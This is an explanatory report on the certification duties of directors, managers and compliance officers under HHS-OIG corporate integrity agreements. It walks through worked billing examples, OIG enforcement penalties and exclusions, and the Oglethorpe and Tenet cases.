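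Certifying can also give people more influence. The law firm Paul Hastings argued that compliance officers should treat the Justice Department's certification as a chance to strengthen their position and their programs. A billing manager might benefit in the same way, because "I can't sign this unless we hire two more coders" is a better argument for a budget than a general worry about errors. But a manager can only use this argument if the company doesn't punish managers who note exceptions in their certifications.

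The main argument against the chain of certifications is that each signer can rely on the one below. The chief executive relies on the head of finance, who relies on the billing manager, who relies on a supervisor. Each signs to the best of his or her knowledge, but may know little more than that the person below signed. The supervisor, who has the least power to refuse to sign, could have checked nothing while everyone above told the truth as they understood it.

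Information can get lost even when nobody lies. Suppose a problem has to pass through four people to reach the chief executive, and each independently passes it on 80 percent of the time. The chief executive then hears about 41 percent of such problems (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). If an auditor who reports directly to the chief executive would also find half of all such problems, the share rises to roughly 70 percent. The percentages are invented, but they suggest that an independent check can help more than making each person in the chain slightly more careful.

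Employees can also sign false statements, as happened at CSHM, a chain of children's dental clinics. OIG excluded the chain in 2014 over alleged repeated material violations of its agreement (Arnold & Porter, 2014).

A large company is probably better off with a chain of certifications than without one, provided the junior signers certify specific facts and someone outside their department checks a sample of those facts. If everyone signs the same general sentence, the chain may be worse than nothing, because it gives executives a reason to stop asking questions.

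### A worked example

Suppose OIG has named the billing manager of a radiology company as a certifying manager. The reporting period ended on December 31, and she has to sign by January 31.

An internal audit of 200 claims from the year found errors in 12, or 6 percent. Five had the wrong code, and staff sent the other seven before a radiologist had signed the scan report. The company has corrected all 12 and repaid what it owed on them.

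The compliance staff are also investigating three hotline reports about her department:

- A coder bills for contrast dye on scans that did not use it.
- A new employee started billing before finishing the required training.
- A supervisor told staff to send claims without waiting for the radiologist's signature.

None of the reports has been settled, but the audit gives some support to the one about the supervisor. The manager asked the IT department to compare the date of every claim with the date its report was signed. Of the 20,000 claims the company sent that year, 640 went out before the report was signed. Since January 10, the billing system has blocked any claim without a signed report.

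In simplified wording, a clean certification would look like this:

> I have had compliance training and understand it. My job includes making sure the billing department follows federal program rules, the agreement and company policies. As far as I know, the department follows the federal program rules and the agreement. I understand that the company and the United States will rely on this statement.

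She can't honestly sign this. Correcting the 12 claims fixes only the ones the auditors sampled. If they chose the sample at random, the error rate for the whole year is probably between 3 and 10 percent, or 600 to 2,000 claims. The knowledge qualifier doesn't help, because she knows many of the claims are wrong even if she can't yet say which.

OIG has no official error rate below which a department counts as compliant. According to Caucci, OIG had removed an error-rate threshold from its claims reviews by 2018. A manager who decides that a 6 percent error rate is "normal for the industry" is therefore using her own standard.

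A certification with exceptions would repeat the same four sentences and then add:

> Exceptions:
>
> 1. The department sent 640 claims last year before a radiologist had signed the reports. The billing system has blocked such claims since January 10. The finance director will work out what we owe by February 20.
> 2. An audit found the wrong code on 5 of 200 claims. This suggests about 500 such errors in the full year, though the number is uncertain. An outside coder will finish looking for them by March 31.
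> 3. The compliance staff are investigating three reports about this department, which concern charges for contrast dye, an employee who billed before completing training, and a supervisor who may have ordered the claims in item 1. I do not yet know whether the reports are accurate.

The facts support this version. She has found the early claims, stopped new ones, roughly estimated the size of the coding problem, and set a date for finding the rest. This version includes the hotline reports because two of them concern possible false billing, and a reader who learned of them later would reasonably feel misled. She could still argue for leaving them out, since an allegation is not a violation. The company should also decide right away whether the early claims are a probable violation that it must report within 30 days.

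A refusal might read:

> I cannot certify that the billing department complies with federal program rules. An audit found errors in 6 percent of claims. Staff are still sending claims before radiologists sign their reports, and I do not know how many claims this affects. The supervisor who may have ordered this still runs the team. I have asked the chief executive to stop these claims and to bring in an outside reviewer.

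She should sign this version if the system still let early claims through, or if she couldn't tell how many there were. She can certify the rest of the department with an exception only if she can say where the problem ends. The last sentence of the refusal goes beyond what OIG requires in 2026, but without it OIG wouldn't learn whether anyone was trying to stop the violation.

The case gets harder if the hotline report accuses the manager herself and the compliance staff have kept it from her to protect the investigation. If she gave the order, she knows that without seeing the report, so a certification that leaves out the early claims is false. If she didn't, she can truthfully sign a certification that omits an allegation the compliance officer knows about. The 2026 text has no procedure for this. The company could ask OIG to name the finance director as a certifying manager for billing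 that year, and the compliance officer could tell the finance director about the allegation before the director signs.

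## What the compliance committee and compliance officer must do

Most of what directors and managers know when they sign comes from the compliance officer and the compliance committee. A director who never visits a billing office learns about its errors from the officer's quarterly report. A manager may hear of a complaint about her own team only if the compliance staff tell her. If the officer is too afraid of the chief executive to report a problem, or the committee overlooks a risk, directors and managers can honestly sign statements that are false.

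### The compliance officer

The compliance officer must be an employee and report to the chief executive or the board. HHS-OIG's 2026 text includes other rules for the job without explaining them, but most of the conflicts they prevent are easy to infer.

| Rule for the compliance officer | Conflict it prevents |
|---|---|
| Does not lead or report to the legal department, or give legal advice | A company's lawyers defend it, which can mean advising it to disclose as little as the law allows |
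| Does not lead or report to finance, or give financial advice | Finance has revenue targets, and repaying Medicare makes them harder to meet |
| Has no responsibility for patient care, billing, coding or claims | The officer would be investigating his or her own work |
| Has no responsibility for medical review or appeals | Someone who has argued that Medicare should pay a claim will be slow to decide that it shouldn't have |
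| Has no responsibility for contracting | The officer would have to question payments to doctors that he or she had negotiated |
| Can go to the board at any time | The chief executive could hold back bad news, especially about the chief executive |
| Reports to the board at least quarterly | An officer who reported only in a crisis would have to decide each time whether to alarm the board |
| Chairs the compliance committee | A department head in the chair could keep his or her own department off the agenda |

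In the 1990s, OIG began pushing companies to separate compliance from legal work, according to an article on JD Supra. Legal counsel still oversees the compliance officer at 15 percent of organizations, according to *Compliance Officers Should be Independent of Legal Counsel* (Kusserow, 2023).

A small company may struggle to pay for a senior person who works only on compliance. In its 2023 guidance, HHS-OIG asks for this only "whenever possible," and it accepts a compliance officer who also handles patient privacy if there are enough staff for both jobs. Under the 2026 text, the company must describe the officer's other duties in the implementation report, and OIG can forbid any it thinks conflict with the role.

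The rules do less to protect the officer's job. A company that replaces its compliance officer has to tell OIG within five days but doesn't have to say why, whereas it has to give reasons for dismissing its IRO. It is therefore easier to quietly remove an officer who has annoyed the chief executive than to remove the IRO.

The officer's powers are also vaguer than the IRO's. The company must give the IRO access to all the records and staff it needs for its reviews. OIG recommends in its guidance that the compliance officer be able to read any relevant document and interview anyone in the organization, but it left these powers out of the 2026 text.

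### The compliance committee

The compliance committee's job is to help the compliance officer run the program. HHS-OIG warns in its guidance that members sometimes think they are supposed to oversee the officer, which is the board's job.

The compliance committee's members are the leaders of the relevant departments, including billing, clinical care, legal and sales. The list in the 2026 text is almost the same as in the 2023 guidance, but it adds artificial intelligence. OIG had already suggested an information technology seat in 2023, although Hall Render presents it as the new one. A company that uses no AI could probably leave the AI seat empty, since the text requires only "relevant" leaders.

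Every committee member must have the authority to speak for their department. If the committee wants to stop a billing practice, the head of billing can agree to stop it in the meeting. A deputy would have to ask first, and the practice could continue until the next quarterly meeting.

The committee has these main duties under the HHS-OIG text:

- work out which laws and rules apply to the company
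- write the compliance policies and review them every year
- monitor internal controls and recommend changes
- decide what training employees need and whether it works, and review the directors' training every year
- develop the disclosure program, through which employees report problems
- run the annual risk assessment
- prepare the plan for the program after the CIA ends.

Members must have training in these duties, but the text has no attendance rule. A committee could meet four times a year with half its members absent and still comply. OIG's guidance recommends considering attendance and participation in each member's performance review and pay.

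The disclosure program is the committee's best protection against managers who hide problems. Employees can report problems directly to the compliance officer or through an anonymous channel. The officer must review every report and record in a log what the investigation found, what the company changed and whether it told the authorities. The officer must also regularly share this information with the committee, the chief executive and the board.

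However, the compliance officer also controls the anonymous channel, so an employee who wants to report the officer is not guaranteed a separate one, although a company can add it. A direct channel to the independent director would be cheap and would solve most of this problem.

### One risk through the five steps

Suppose a chain of 30 urgent care clinics has a CIA whose reporting periods match the calendar year. In January, 12 of the clinics start using software that reads doctors' notes and suggests billing codes. Medicare pays about $40 more for a visit coded as complex. The committee carries out its risk assessment in September.

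1. **Identify the risk.** The head of billing compares the clinics, as HHS-OIG suggests in its guidance. At the 12 clinics with the software, the share of Medicare visits coded as complex has risen from 38 to 52 percent. At the other 18 it is still 38 percent. A coder has also told the compliance officer that her supervisor discourages staff from overriding the software.
2. **Assess how severe it is.** The 12 clinics bill Medicare for 60,000 visits a year, so a rise of 14 percentage points means 8,400 more complex visits and $336,000 more from Medicare. Some of that may be legitimate, because doctors may have undercharged before. But the head of AI explains that the software counts every condition in the notes, including ones the doctor didn't treat.
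3. **Rank it.** The company plans to install the software at the other 18 clinics in the spring. If they are of similar size, the extra payments would reach about $840,000 a year. The committee puts this risk first, ahead of a backlog in training.
4. **Draw up a plan.** The committee postpones the installation and orders an audit of 100 visits from each group of clinics. The auditors come from outside the billing department, and a clinician checks whether the care was necessary. They find that 15 of the 100 visits at the software clinics had too high a code, against 4 at the others. The true gap could be anywhere from about 3 to 19 points, but it is unlikely to be chance. The company starts repaying Medicare, and from November a doctor has to confirm every complex code.
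5. **Monitor whether the plan works.** By late January the share of complex visits has fallen to 42 percent, but 9 of 100 newly sampled visits still have too high a code. In samples this small, that isn't clearly better than 15. The committee looks further and finds that supervisors still earn bonuses for revenue per visit.

The last step, in which OIG requires the company to monitor whether the plan is reducing the risk, is the easiest to do badly. A committee that only checked whether people had completed their tasks would have closed the matter in November, because the company had finished its audit and changed its procedure.

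Before September, the billing manager, the directors and the chief executive could have honestly signed statements with no exceptions. By February, the billing manager has to list the coding errors as an exception, and the directors have to decide whether a program is effective if it found the problem but hasn't fixed it.

The assessment depends on the committee's willingness to look for risks and rank them honestly. OIG sets no scale for severity, and the people ranking the risks run the departments that would bear the cost of fixing them. The head of sales, for example, has a reason to call a sales risk minor. The company sends OIG a summary of the risks it identified, so a risk that nobody raised doesn't appear in the summary.

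### The report certification

In both the implementation report and the annual reports, the chief executive and the compliance officer each certify, under the HHS-OIG text, that:

- to the best of his or her knowledge, the company complies with all the requirements of the CIA, except as the report describes
- to the best of his or her knowledge, the company has procedures reasonably designed to keep its arrangements with referral sources within the laws on kickbacks and self-referral
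- to the best of his or her knowledge, the company has followed the extra rules for new and renewed arrangements, such as completing the review and approval process before any money changes hands
- he or she has reviewed the report, has made reasonable inquiry into its content and believes it is accurate and truthful
- he or she understands that the United States will rely on the certification.

In the annual report they also certify, to the best of their knowledge, that the company gave the IRO complete and accurate documents. This matters because the IRO can only test what it knows about. If a company leaves its worst contracts out of the tracking system, a random sample will never include them.

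Modern Nuclear's agreement includes the two statements about arrangements because of the type of case. OIG officials told GAO that OIG includes provisions on kickbacks and self-referral only when the company's conduct involved the laws against them.

| | Board resolution | Management certification | Report certification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main claim | The compliance program is effective | The department complies | The report is accurate and the company complies with the CIA |
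| Compliance with federal program rules in general | The program is effective in meeting them | The department follows them | Not covered |
| Inquiry the signer claims to have made | Into the program's operations | None | Into the report's content |
| If the signer can't sign | Written explanation | Exceptions, or a written explanation | Exceptions in the report, but no procedure for a refusal |

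The report certification covers less than it appears to, because a company can comply with its CIA and still submit false claims. The chief executive partly fills this gap by also signing a management certification, in which the "department" is presumably the whole company.

OIG doesn't explain why the two officers must state that they made an inquiry and managers don't have to. The likely reason is that managers describe work they supervise every day, while the officers vouch for a long document that other people compiled. Neither officer personally counted the training records or checked every employee against the exclusion lists.

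This reasoning is weaker for a manager with several hundred employees, who also relies on other people's figures. OIG could reasonably require that manager to make an inquiry too.

The inquiry covers only the report's content. The signer claims that the company complies with the CIA only to the best of the signer's knowledge, and that claim requires no separate inquiry. In practice the two claims overlap, because the report has to describe most of what the CIA requires. A careful chief executive would ask who supplied each important figure, have someone check a sample against the original records, and read the managers' exceptions before signing.

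The compliance officer is in a harder position. He or she designed much of the program, chairs its main committee and certifies the results. An officer who answers to the chief executive and disagrees with the report would have to contradict the boss in front of OIG. Separate certifications at least prevent the chief executive from signing for both of them.

### The statement on generative AI

A company has to disclose its use of generative AI in the annual reports but not in the implementation report.

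Arnold & Porter says the new text defines generative AI, but HHS-OIG only spells out the abbreviation. A chatbot that drafts a training policy clearly counts as generative AI. A spelling tool that occasionally rewrites a sentence might count too, so a cautious company would mention it.

A company would be unwise to treat explaining its use of AI as optional, because the explanation is on the list of things every annual report must include. OIG did write that the company "should" explain this use, and in its guidance OIG uses "should" only for voluntary advice.

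The larger gap is that the company has to confirm accuracy only for the parts of the report that AI drafted or helped with. Suppose a company uses AI to sort employees' complaints by urgency, and the software marks a serious kickback allegation as minor. The company has to disclose that it used the software, but it doesn't have to check that the sorting was right. The urgent care chain might not have to mention its coding software in this statement at all, since the software is part of billing, not the compliance program.

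OIG prescribes no method for checking the report either. If AI summarized the disclosure log, someone should check the summary against the log entry by entry, especially for missing complaints. The chief executive and the compliance officer still certify that the report is accurate, regardless of who or what wrote it.

### How OIG checks

OIG assigns a staff lawyer or program analyst to monitor each agreement. When GAO reviewed this in 2018, a team of eight, including two paralegals, handled most of the agreements with help from other OIG lawyers. Under OIG's internal guidance, monitors had 30 days to review an implementation report and 60 days to review an annual report. If something was missing or unclear, monitors usually asked the company for more information before considering a penalty.

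Along with the risk summary, the monitor automatically receives the dates of committee meetings and a summary of the disclosures that concern federal programs, but must request the minutes and the full disclosure log. These records are most useful when read together. If the urgent care chain's log showed the coder's complaint, but the committee's minutes never mentioned it and the billing manager certified without exceptions, the monitor would have reason to ask about the discrepancy, which might not be apparent from the annual report alone.

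The monitor also receives the IRO's full report. The IRO must meet the government's auditing standards for independence and keep work papers detailed enough for someone else to verify its conclusions. If the company produces documents after the IRO has finished its initial review, the IRO must describe them in its report, which makes it riskier for the company to fill gaps in the file afterwards. At Modern Nuclear, though, the IRO reviews only arrangements with referral sources, not the quality of the committee's risk assessment.

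Employees who agree to an interview with OIG can choose whether a company representative is present. Interviews take place at the employee's workplace during business hours unless the employee and OIG agree to meet elsewhere. This default may discourage someone who doesn't want a supervisor to know about the interview.

OIG can also visit without warning. GAO counted 211 site visits under 155 agreements between July 2005 and July 2017, or about 18 a year. Those 155 were 24 percent of the agreements OIG signed in that time, so most companies had not been visited, although some of their agreements still had years to run. Two officials typically spent a day or a day and a half on site. They might read training records and policies, meet the compliance officer or directors, and tour the facility.

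Monitors choose which sites to visit mainly based on specific concerns. This is a sensible use of a small staff, but a company with a convincing annual report has little reason to expect a visit. Random visits to even a few such companies would give OIG a better idea of how often their reports are wrong.

When OIG did look closely, it sometimes found serious problems. Site visits and claims reviews uncovered billing failures at a hospice company that led to a then-record penalty of more than $3 million. OIG made ten visits to six of another company's locations and eventually excluded the company.

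## What OIG does when a duty is missed or a certification is false

Most breaches never lead to a penalty. OIG officials told GAO that the most common breach is a late report, and that they usually start by contacting the company. Every two weeks, one official checked a list of companies whose reports were more than 14 days late. If more weeks pass without an answer, OIG sends a letter demanding money, and a company that ignores the letter can lose its right to bill Medicare.

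### What a breach costs

When a company breaches the agreement, OIG may demand stipulated penalties, which are sums fixed in the agreement. Under the 2026 text, OIG can charge up to $2,500 for each day a company misses a duty. The daily penalty applies to nearly every duty in the agreement, including those covering the board's meetings, the Compliance Expert, the management certifications and the annual report. OIG can also charge up to $50,000 for each false certification or other false statement made to it. It set the same amounts for Family Health Care Associates, so they appear to be standard.

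The company pays these penalties, not the person who signed. A director who signs a false resolution owes OIG nothing under the agreement but could be sued or prosecuted under other laws. The exception is an owner who is personally a party to the agreement, as doctors with their own practices often are.

OIG officials told GAO that the penalty amounts are not negotiable and had stayed the same for many years, with one exception. Around 2012 or 2013, OIG raised the penalty for a false certification from $5,000 to $50,000 to signal the seriousness of the offense. The penalty went from matching that for a two-day delay in sending an annual report to matching that for a 20-day delay.

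A company that submits its board resolution 30 days late could owe $75,000, more than it would owe for a false resolution submitted on time. This still gives the company a financial incentive to submit a false resolution rather than a late one, although a false resolution also exposes it to exclusion.

For a large company, $50,000 is very little, about 0.4 percent of what Quest paid to settle the allegations about free entertainment. Sixteen separately signed false management certifications could cost $800,000. A false board resolution probably counts as one certification however many directors sign it, because the board is making a single statement. OIG doesn't specify this, though.

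OIG may also have accidentally weakened the daily penalties. Its December 2025 agreement with Bethany Medical Center (HHS-OIG, 2025) listed a separate $2,500 penalty for each section. The 2026 text has one penalty for each day the company fails to comply with "any" of the listed sections. A company that missed both its board training and its risk assessment could argue that it owes $2,500 a day, not $5,000. OIG would probably reply that daily penalties can run at the same time for separate failures. The Departmental Appeals Board, which hears appeals within HHS, accepted that argument in 2020, but under an earlier agreement.

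### When a breach can lead to exclusion

OIG can exclude a company for a material breach, which is any breach the agreement lists as grounds for exclusion. The list includes false certifications, so a single one is enough. Whether OIG can exclude a company for missing another duty related to the signed statements depends on where OIG put that duty in the agreement.

| What goes wrong | Maximum penalty | Material breach immediately? |
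|---|---|---|
| The board skips a quarterly meeting | $2,500 a day | No |
| A manager certifies without consulting any source in the department | $2,500 a day | No, unless the certification is also false |
| The compliance officer misses a quarterly report to the board | $2,500 a day | Yes |
| The annual report lacks the board resolution or a management certification, with no explanation | $2,500 a day | Yes, because the report is incomplete |
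| Anyone makes a false certification to OIG for the company | $50,000 each | Yes |

A missed board or management duty usually becomes a material breach only if the company still fails to comply after OIG has demanded a penalty for it. If the board skips a required meeting, the penalty demand is in effect a warning. But leaving the board's resolution out of the annual report is a material breach without any prior demand, because any failure to meet the reporting requirements counts as one.

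OIG is stricter about the compliance officer's duties than about the directors'. If the officer fails to report to the board in one quarter, OIG could start the exclusion process right away. If the officer is ready to report but the directors don't meet, OIG has to demand a penalty first, unless it also treats the missing report as a breach.

To exclude a company, OIG first sends a notice of material breach, and the company has 20 days to respond with information and documents. If OIG still wants to exclude the company, it sends a second letter, and the exclusion takes effect 20 days later unless the company appeals. Each material breach can bring up to five years of exclusion, so two false certifications could in theory lead to ten. When the period ends, the company must apply for reinstatement.

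OIG doesn't have to exclude anyone, even for a clear breach. But an OIG official told GAO that a company that receives a notice of material breach after so many earlier steps is unlikely to fix the problem satisfactorily.

### How a company can appeal

A company has 20 days from the date of a penalty demand or exclusion letter to request a hearing before an administrative law judge at HHS. Either side can then appeal to the Departmental Appeals Board. The company has agreed not to go to court after that.

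The company has to prove that it complied fully and on time. Neither side gets discovery, the usual right to demand documents and testimony from an opponent before a hearing. The lack of discovery hurts the company more, because OIG can already inspect the company's records under the agreement and the company can't inspect OIG's.

In a penalty case, the judge decides only whether the company complied and, if not, for how long. In April 2025, an HHS judge applied these limits in the case of Azizulah Kamali, a California doctor with a three-year integrity agreement. His first annual report was due on October 13, 2023, after a short extension. OIG sent reminders in October and November, then demanded $22,000 on January 3. He sent the report the next day, but it lacked the required training information and proof that he had refunded an estimated overpayment of $66,444.60.

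Kamali argued that the requirements had confused him and that he couldn't afford the penalty. The judge expressed sympathy but found both points irrelevant, and upheld the full $22,000. OIG had been fairly lenient, since the report was at least 82 days late and his agreement allowed OIG to demand $1,000 a day, or $82,000.

These rules work well for a late report, because the dates show whether it was late. It is less clear what a company would have to prove if OIG accused it of a false certification. The company might have to show that the statement was true, but it could argue that OIG has to prove the statement false, because OIG bears the burden on any issue the agreement doesn't assign to the company. If the burden does fall on the company, the vagueness of the board resolution becomes a problem for the board, because it is hard to prove that a compliance program is "effective."

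OIG made exclusion appeals harder for companies between December 2025 and the 2026 text, though it relaxed the rule on extensions.

| | December 2025 agreement | 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| Time to appeal a penalty | 15 business days | 20 days |
| Time to appeal an exclusion | 25 days | 20 days |
| Time to answer a notice of material breach | 30 days | 20 days |
| Who must prove compliance in an exclusion appeal | Not stated | The company |
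| Latest time to request an extension | Five business days before the deadline | One day before the deadline |

If the judge rules for OIG, the exclusion takes effect 20 days later, even if the company appeals again. If the company then wins before the Departmental Appeals Board, it is reinstated as of the date it was excluded. But by then it may have gone months without federal payments, which a business that depends on Medicare might not survive.

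A company can delay enforcement for a long time by appealing a penalty. HHS-OIG's web page *Corporate Integrity Agreement Enforcement* describes a November 2018 demand for $1,322,500 from Friendship Home Health, which had failed to repay overpayments. The company lost before the judge in October 2019 and before the appeals board in June 2020. In January 2021, 26 months after the demand, OIG excluded Grace and Theophilus Egbujor, who had not paid the penalty.

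### How often OIG uses these powers

GAO counted the actions OIG took under the 652 agreements it signed between July 2005 and July 2017.

| Action | Number | Per 100 agreements |
|---|---|---|
| Letters demanding penalties | 41 | 6.3 |
| Notices of material breach | 10, under six agreements | 1.5 |
| Letters citing a false certification | 5 | 0.8 |
| Entities excluded | 4 | 0.6 |

The median penalty demand was $18,000. OIG collected about $5.4 million in total, more than half of it from Kindred Healthcare, which paid $3.07 million in 2016 over its hospice billing. OIG excluded four entities in twelve years, one for failing to pay a settlement and three for other breaches.

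OIG sent five letters about false certifications, or about one for every 130 agreements. The rate per certification is much lower, because under the usual terms two officers certify six reports over five years. Many of the 652 agreements were shorter or still had years to run, but even at an average of four certifications each, OIG would have sent one letter for roughly every 520 certifications. Few of these certifications would have come from department managers. In a GAO sample of 23 CIAs, only 12 required management certifications.

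The low rate could mean that nearly everyone signs honestly, or that OIG misses most false certifications. OIG officials told GAO that most companies comply, but OIG had not visited most of them, and a false statement about a department is hard to detect without a visit.

OIG's public list of penalties and material breaches, which goes back to 2013, is the main source for later years. HHS-OIG posted nothing on it between September 1, 2021 and April 3, 2025. It then posted four actions in 2025:

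- a judge's decision upholding the $22,000 demand against Kamali
- $74,000 from another doctor, Charles Nevels
- $1,600 from Connex Family Services
- $7,500 from Tri-Med Family Care.

Kamali, Nevels and Connex had integrity agreements and Tri-Med had a recipient compliance agreement, so none of the four cases involved a full CIA. As of August 2026, HHS-OIG had posted no newer penalty for breaching an agreement. Its only entry for 2026 was a $37,000 settlement with Walgreens for allegedly employing an excluded person, which OIG classes separately.

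OIG kept enforcing its agreements during the gap. It first demanded money from Kamali in January 2024, but posted the case only after the judge's decision 15 months later. It also posted other kinds of settlements in 2023, so its staff were still updating the page. OIG probably penalized fewer companies in those years, but the list is too incomplete to show how many fewer. As of August 2026, the list didn't include Oglethorpe, the largest recent exclusion for violating a CIA.

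### Penalties over board and management duties

OIG has imposed small penalties on companies for failing to keep their boards informed. In October 2018, Pediatric Services of America paid $22,500 because its compliance officer had not reported directly to the board in the first quarter of 2017 and its compliance committee had not met every quarter that year. A month later, the nursing home operator Cornerstone Healthcare Services paid $15,000 because its compliance officer had not reported to its governing body in either of the first two quarters of 2018.

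At $2,500 a day, Cornerstone's penalty equals six days of delay, although the first report was at least three months late. OIG evidently doesn't charge for every day it could. A few months later, it charged Cornerstone $22,500 for failing to pay two invoices from its quality-of-care monitor, which was more than the penalty for leaving its board without a compliance report for half a year.

Four California nursing facilities paid a total of $115,000 in November 2019 because they were late in hiring a Compliance Expert and failed to track and review their arrangements with referral sources. OIG did not publish how much was for the late hiring.

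False certifications are even rarer. OIG described 41 actions on its enforcement page between March 2013 and January 2021, and only two of the descriptions mention a false certification.

The first company was CSHM, the chain of children's dental clinics. GAO found that OIG sent the company five notices of material breach between March 2012 and January 2014. In the last notice, OIG accused it of submitting false certifications "from employees" about compliance with federal program rules and the CIA. These were probably management certifications, which cover the same two subjects. OIG issued a notice of exclusion in March 2014, and the five-year exclusion took effect that September.

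Barnes & Thornburg's *HHS-OIG Flexes Enforcement Muscle on Corporate Integrity Agreements* (2026) attributes the false certifications to the chief compliance officer, but OIG's description is the better source. OIG also accused CSHM of failing to train its staff, refund overpayments and report serious problems with patient care. Because of these other accusations, the case doesn't show whether OIG would exclude a company for false certifications alone.

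The second company was Kalispell Regional Healthcare, a hospital system in Montana, which paid $65,000 in September 2019. It had not trained six board members within 90 days and had falsely certified that it complied with all the requirements of its CIA. If OIG charged the full $50,000 for the false certification, the penalty for the late training was only $15,000.

The false statement at Kalispell was probably a report certification, and it would have been unusually easy to disprove because anyone could check the company's list of directors against the training deadline. OIG would find it much harder to show that a board was wrong to call its program effective, or that a billing manager knew about errors she left out.

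### Oglethorpe

Before Oglethorpe, most companies that OIG excluded for breaching an agreement were small, and several had stopped responding. An Indiana ambulance company lost its federal payments in 2019 after it failed to submit an annual report, pay a $25,000 penalty or request a hearing. Oglethorpe was larger and operated psychiatric hospitals in Florida, Louisiana and Ohio.

Oglethorpe signed its CIA in January 2021. According to HHS-OIG's *Corporate Integrity Agreement with Oglethorpe, Inc*, the company and its Ohio facilities had agreed to pay $10.25 million over allegations that they gave patients free long-distance transportation and admitted people who didn't need inpatient psychiatric care.

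In the second settlement, on May 27, 2026, Oglethorpe, its founder, its chief executive and its chief operating officer agreed to pay $32 million, according to the Justice Department's *Oglethorpe Inc. and Top Executives Agree to Pay $32M*. The government alleged that, from 2021 on, they knowingly kept Medicare overpayments that the company's own consultants had identified. The settlement did not determine liability. Because the company had violated its CIA, all four also agreed to a ten-year exclusion starting in July 2026.

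In the Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement*, the alleged misconduct is keeping the overpayments, and the department doesn't specify which terms of the CIA the company violated. Under the usual terms, the chief executive would have certified several reports to OIG during those years, but the government did not accuse anyone of making a false certification to OIG.

The whistleblowers did allege false certifications of another kind. Constantine Cannon's *Oglethorpe and Three Executives Agree to Pay $32 Million* (2026) quotes their complaint, which alleges that an employee got a psychiatrist to backdate missing certifications for 48 patients. Those were medical records about individual patients' treatment, unrelated to the company's statements to OIG.

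The three executives' exclusion is the harshest personal consequence in any of these cases. OIG could not have imposed it under its standard CIA terms, which allow it to exclude the company for a material breach but not the company's managers. The executives accepted exclusion in a separate agreement in July 2025, while the whistleblowers' lawsuit against them was still pending. The lawsuit probably gave the government leverage that the CIA alone would not have provided.

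The four whistleblowers were a nurse and three former managers, including the chief fiscal officer and a regional director of operations. OIG often requires managers in such jobs to sign management certifications. These three may or may not have had to sign them, but they took their allegations to the government through a whistleblower lawsuit.

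## Whether the person who signs is ever held liable

The company pays the stipulated penalty for a false certification, so the government has to use a law outside the agreement to punish the person who signed it, and it has four main options. In two long cases it pursued former executives of Tenet Healthcare, the hospital chain whose 2006 agreement became the early model for board duties. Judges dismissed both cases because the government had taken too long, without deciding whether the certifications were false.

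### Four routes to the individual

| Route | What the government must prove about the signer's state of mind | Effect of "to the best of my knowledge" | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| False statements law (18 U.S.C. 1001) | Knew the statement was false and that making it was unlawful | Protects a signer who didn't know about the violation | Up to five years in prison |
| False Claims Act | Knew it was false, deliberately avoided finding out, or was reckless about the truth | Less protection for a signer who ignored warnings | Three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim |
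| Mail, wire, health care or major fraud | Intended to defraud | Almost none for someone who took part in the scheme | Up to 10 or 20 years in prison, depending on the charge |
| Exclusion because of a role in a sanctioned company | For an owner, knew or should have known of the misconduct; for an officer or managing employee, nothing | None for officers and managing employees | No federal program payments for anything the person supplies |

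The false statements law fits a false certification most closely. It covers lies to federal agencies that are material, meaning they could influence what the agency does. The signer's acknowledgment that the United States will rely on the certification helps prove that a lie in it is material. A later agreement between the U.S. Department of Justice (2016) and Tenet went further. It required Tenet's chief executive and chief financial officer to certify at the end that the company had met its disclosure duties, and it stated in advance that their certification would be material under this law.

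With the knowledge qualifier, "the department complies" means something close to "I know of no violation." A prosecutor then needs a specific violation and a document or witness showing that the signer knew about it before signing. Statements without the qualifier are easier to test. A chief executive who certifies that he reviewed a report he never opened has lied about his own conduct, even if he knew of no violation at the company.

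A manager who left an alarming audit unread is at greater risk of liability under the False Claims Act, because recklessness is enough. But the false statement must also be material, meaning that it matters to a payment. Under the Supreme Court's 2016 *Escobar* decision, it is strong evidence against materiality if the government pays a claim despite knowing that the company broke a rule. A signer could use OIG's leniency as a defense by showing that Medicare kept paying companies after OIG caught them making false certifications.

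Fraud charges carry the longest sentences but require the most proof. The certification is usually one piece of evidence that someone was hiding a scheme, and prosecutors must also prove the scheme itself.

In theory, exclusion is the easiest way to hold a signer liable. If OIG excludes a company, or a court convicts it of certain offenses, OIG can exclude its officers and managing employees because of the jobs they hold, without showing that they knew about the misconduct. However, OIG rarely excludes companies, and it may be unable to exclude an executive who has already resigned, because the law covers people who currently hold those jobs. OIG can also exclude someone for his or her own fraud or kickbacks, as HHS Office of Inspector General's *OIG Executes Tenet Corporate Integrity Agreement* explains, but then it has to prove them. The Oglethorpe executives agreed to be excluded, so OIG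 didn't have to prove its case against them.

### One company, three settlements

Tenet and its predecessor, National Medical Enterprises, settled major fraud cases in 1994, 2006 and 2016. Each time, the government asked someone at the company to certify.

| | 1994 | 2006 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main allegations | Fraud and kickbacks, including at psychiatric hospitals | Inflated Medicare claims and kickbacks to doctors | Payments to prenatal clinics for referring patients |
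| Amount | More than $350 million | More than $900 million | About $513 million |
| Oversight | CIA, with yearly reports through 1999 | Five-year CIA | Independent monitor for three years |
| Who certified | The corporate integrity program director, under oath | Senior corporate managers, including regional senior vice presidents | The chief executive and the chief financial officer |

In the 2006 settlement, the U.S. Department of Justice alleged that Tenet had certified compliance every year under its first agreement while knowing that it was billing Medicare for diagnoses the patients' records didn't support. OIG, which suspected Tenet of false certifications, responded by requiring more certifications from more people and a resolution from a board committee.

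Under the second agreement, hospital chief executives and finance chiefs also had to complete quarterly certifications disclosing possible violations, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Atlanta Medical Center, Inc* (2016). Senior managers relied on these when they signed their own certifications for OIG.

Meanwhile, executives at four Tenet hospitals were paying for referrals and falsifying records to hide the payments. The scheme ran for at least ten years, including all of the second agreement, and two of the hospitals pleaded guilty to conspiracy in October 2016. A chain of certifications is much less useful when senior people at the bottom of the chain are committing the violation.

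In the 2016 settlement, Tenet paid $368 million to resolve civil claims, and the two hospitals forfeited about $145 million. The Justice Department agreed not to prosecute the parent company or the subsidiary that owned the hospitals, but it made no such promise to any individual.

### United States v. Sulzbach

Christi Sulzbach was an in-house lawyer at National Medical Enterprises when it signed one of the first CIAs in June 1994. She became its corporate integrity program director, and every year she swore that, to the best of her "knowledge and belief," the company was "in material compliance" with the agreement and with federal program rules. "Material compliance" was a looser standard than OIG sets for signers today, since a small violation would not have made the statement false.

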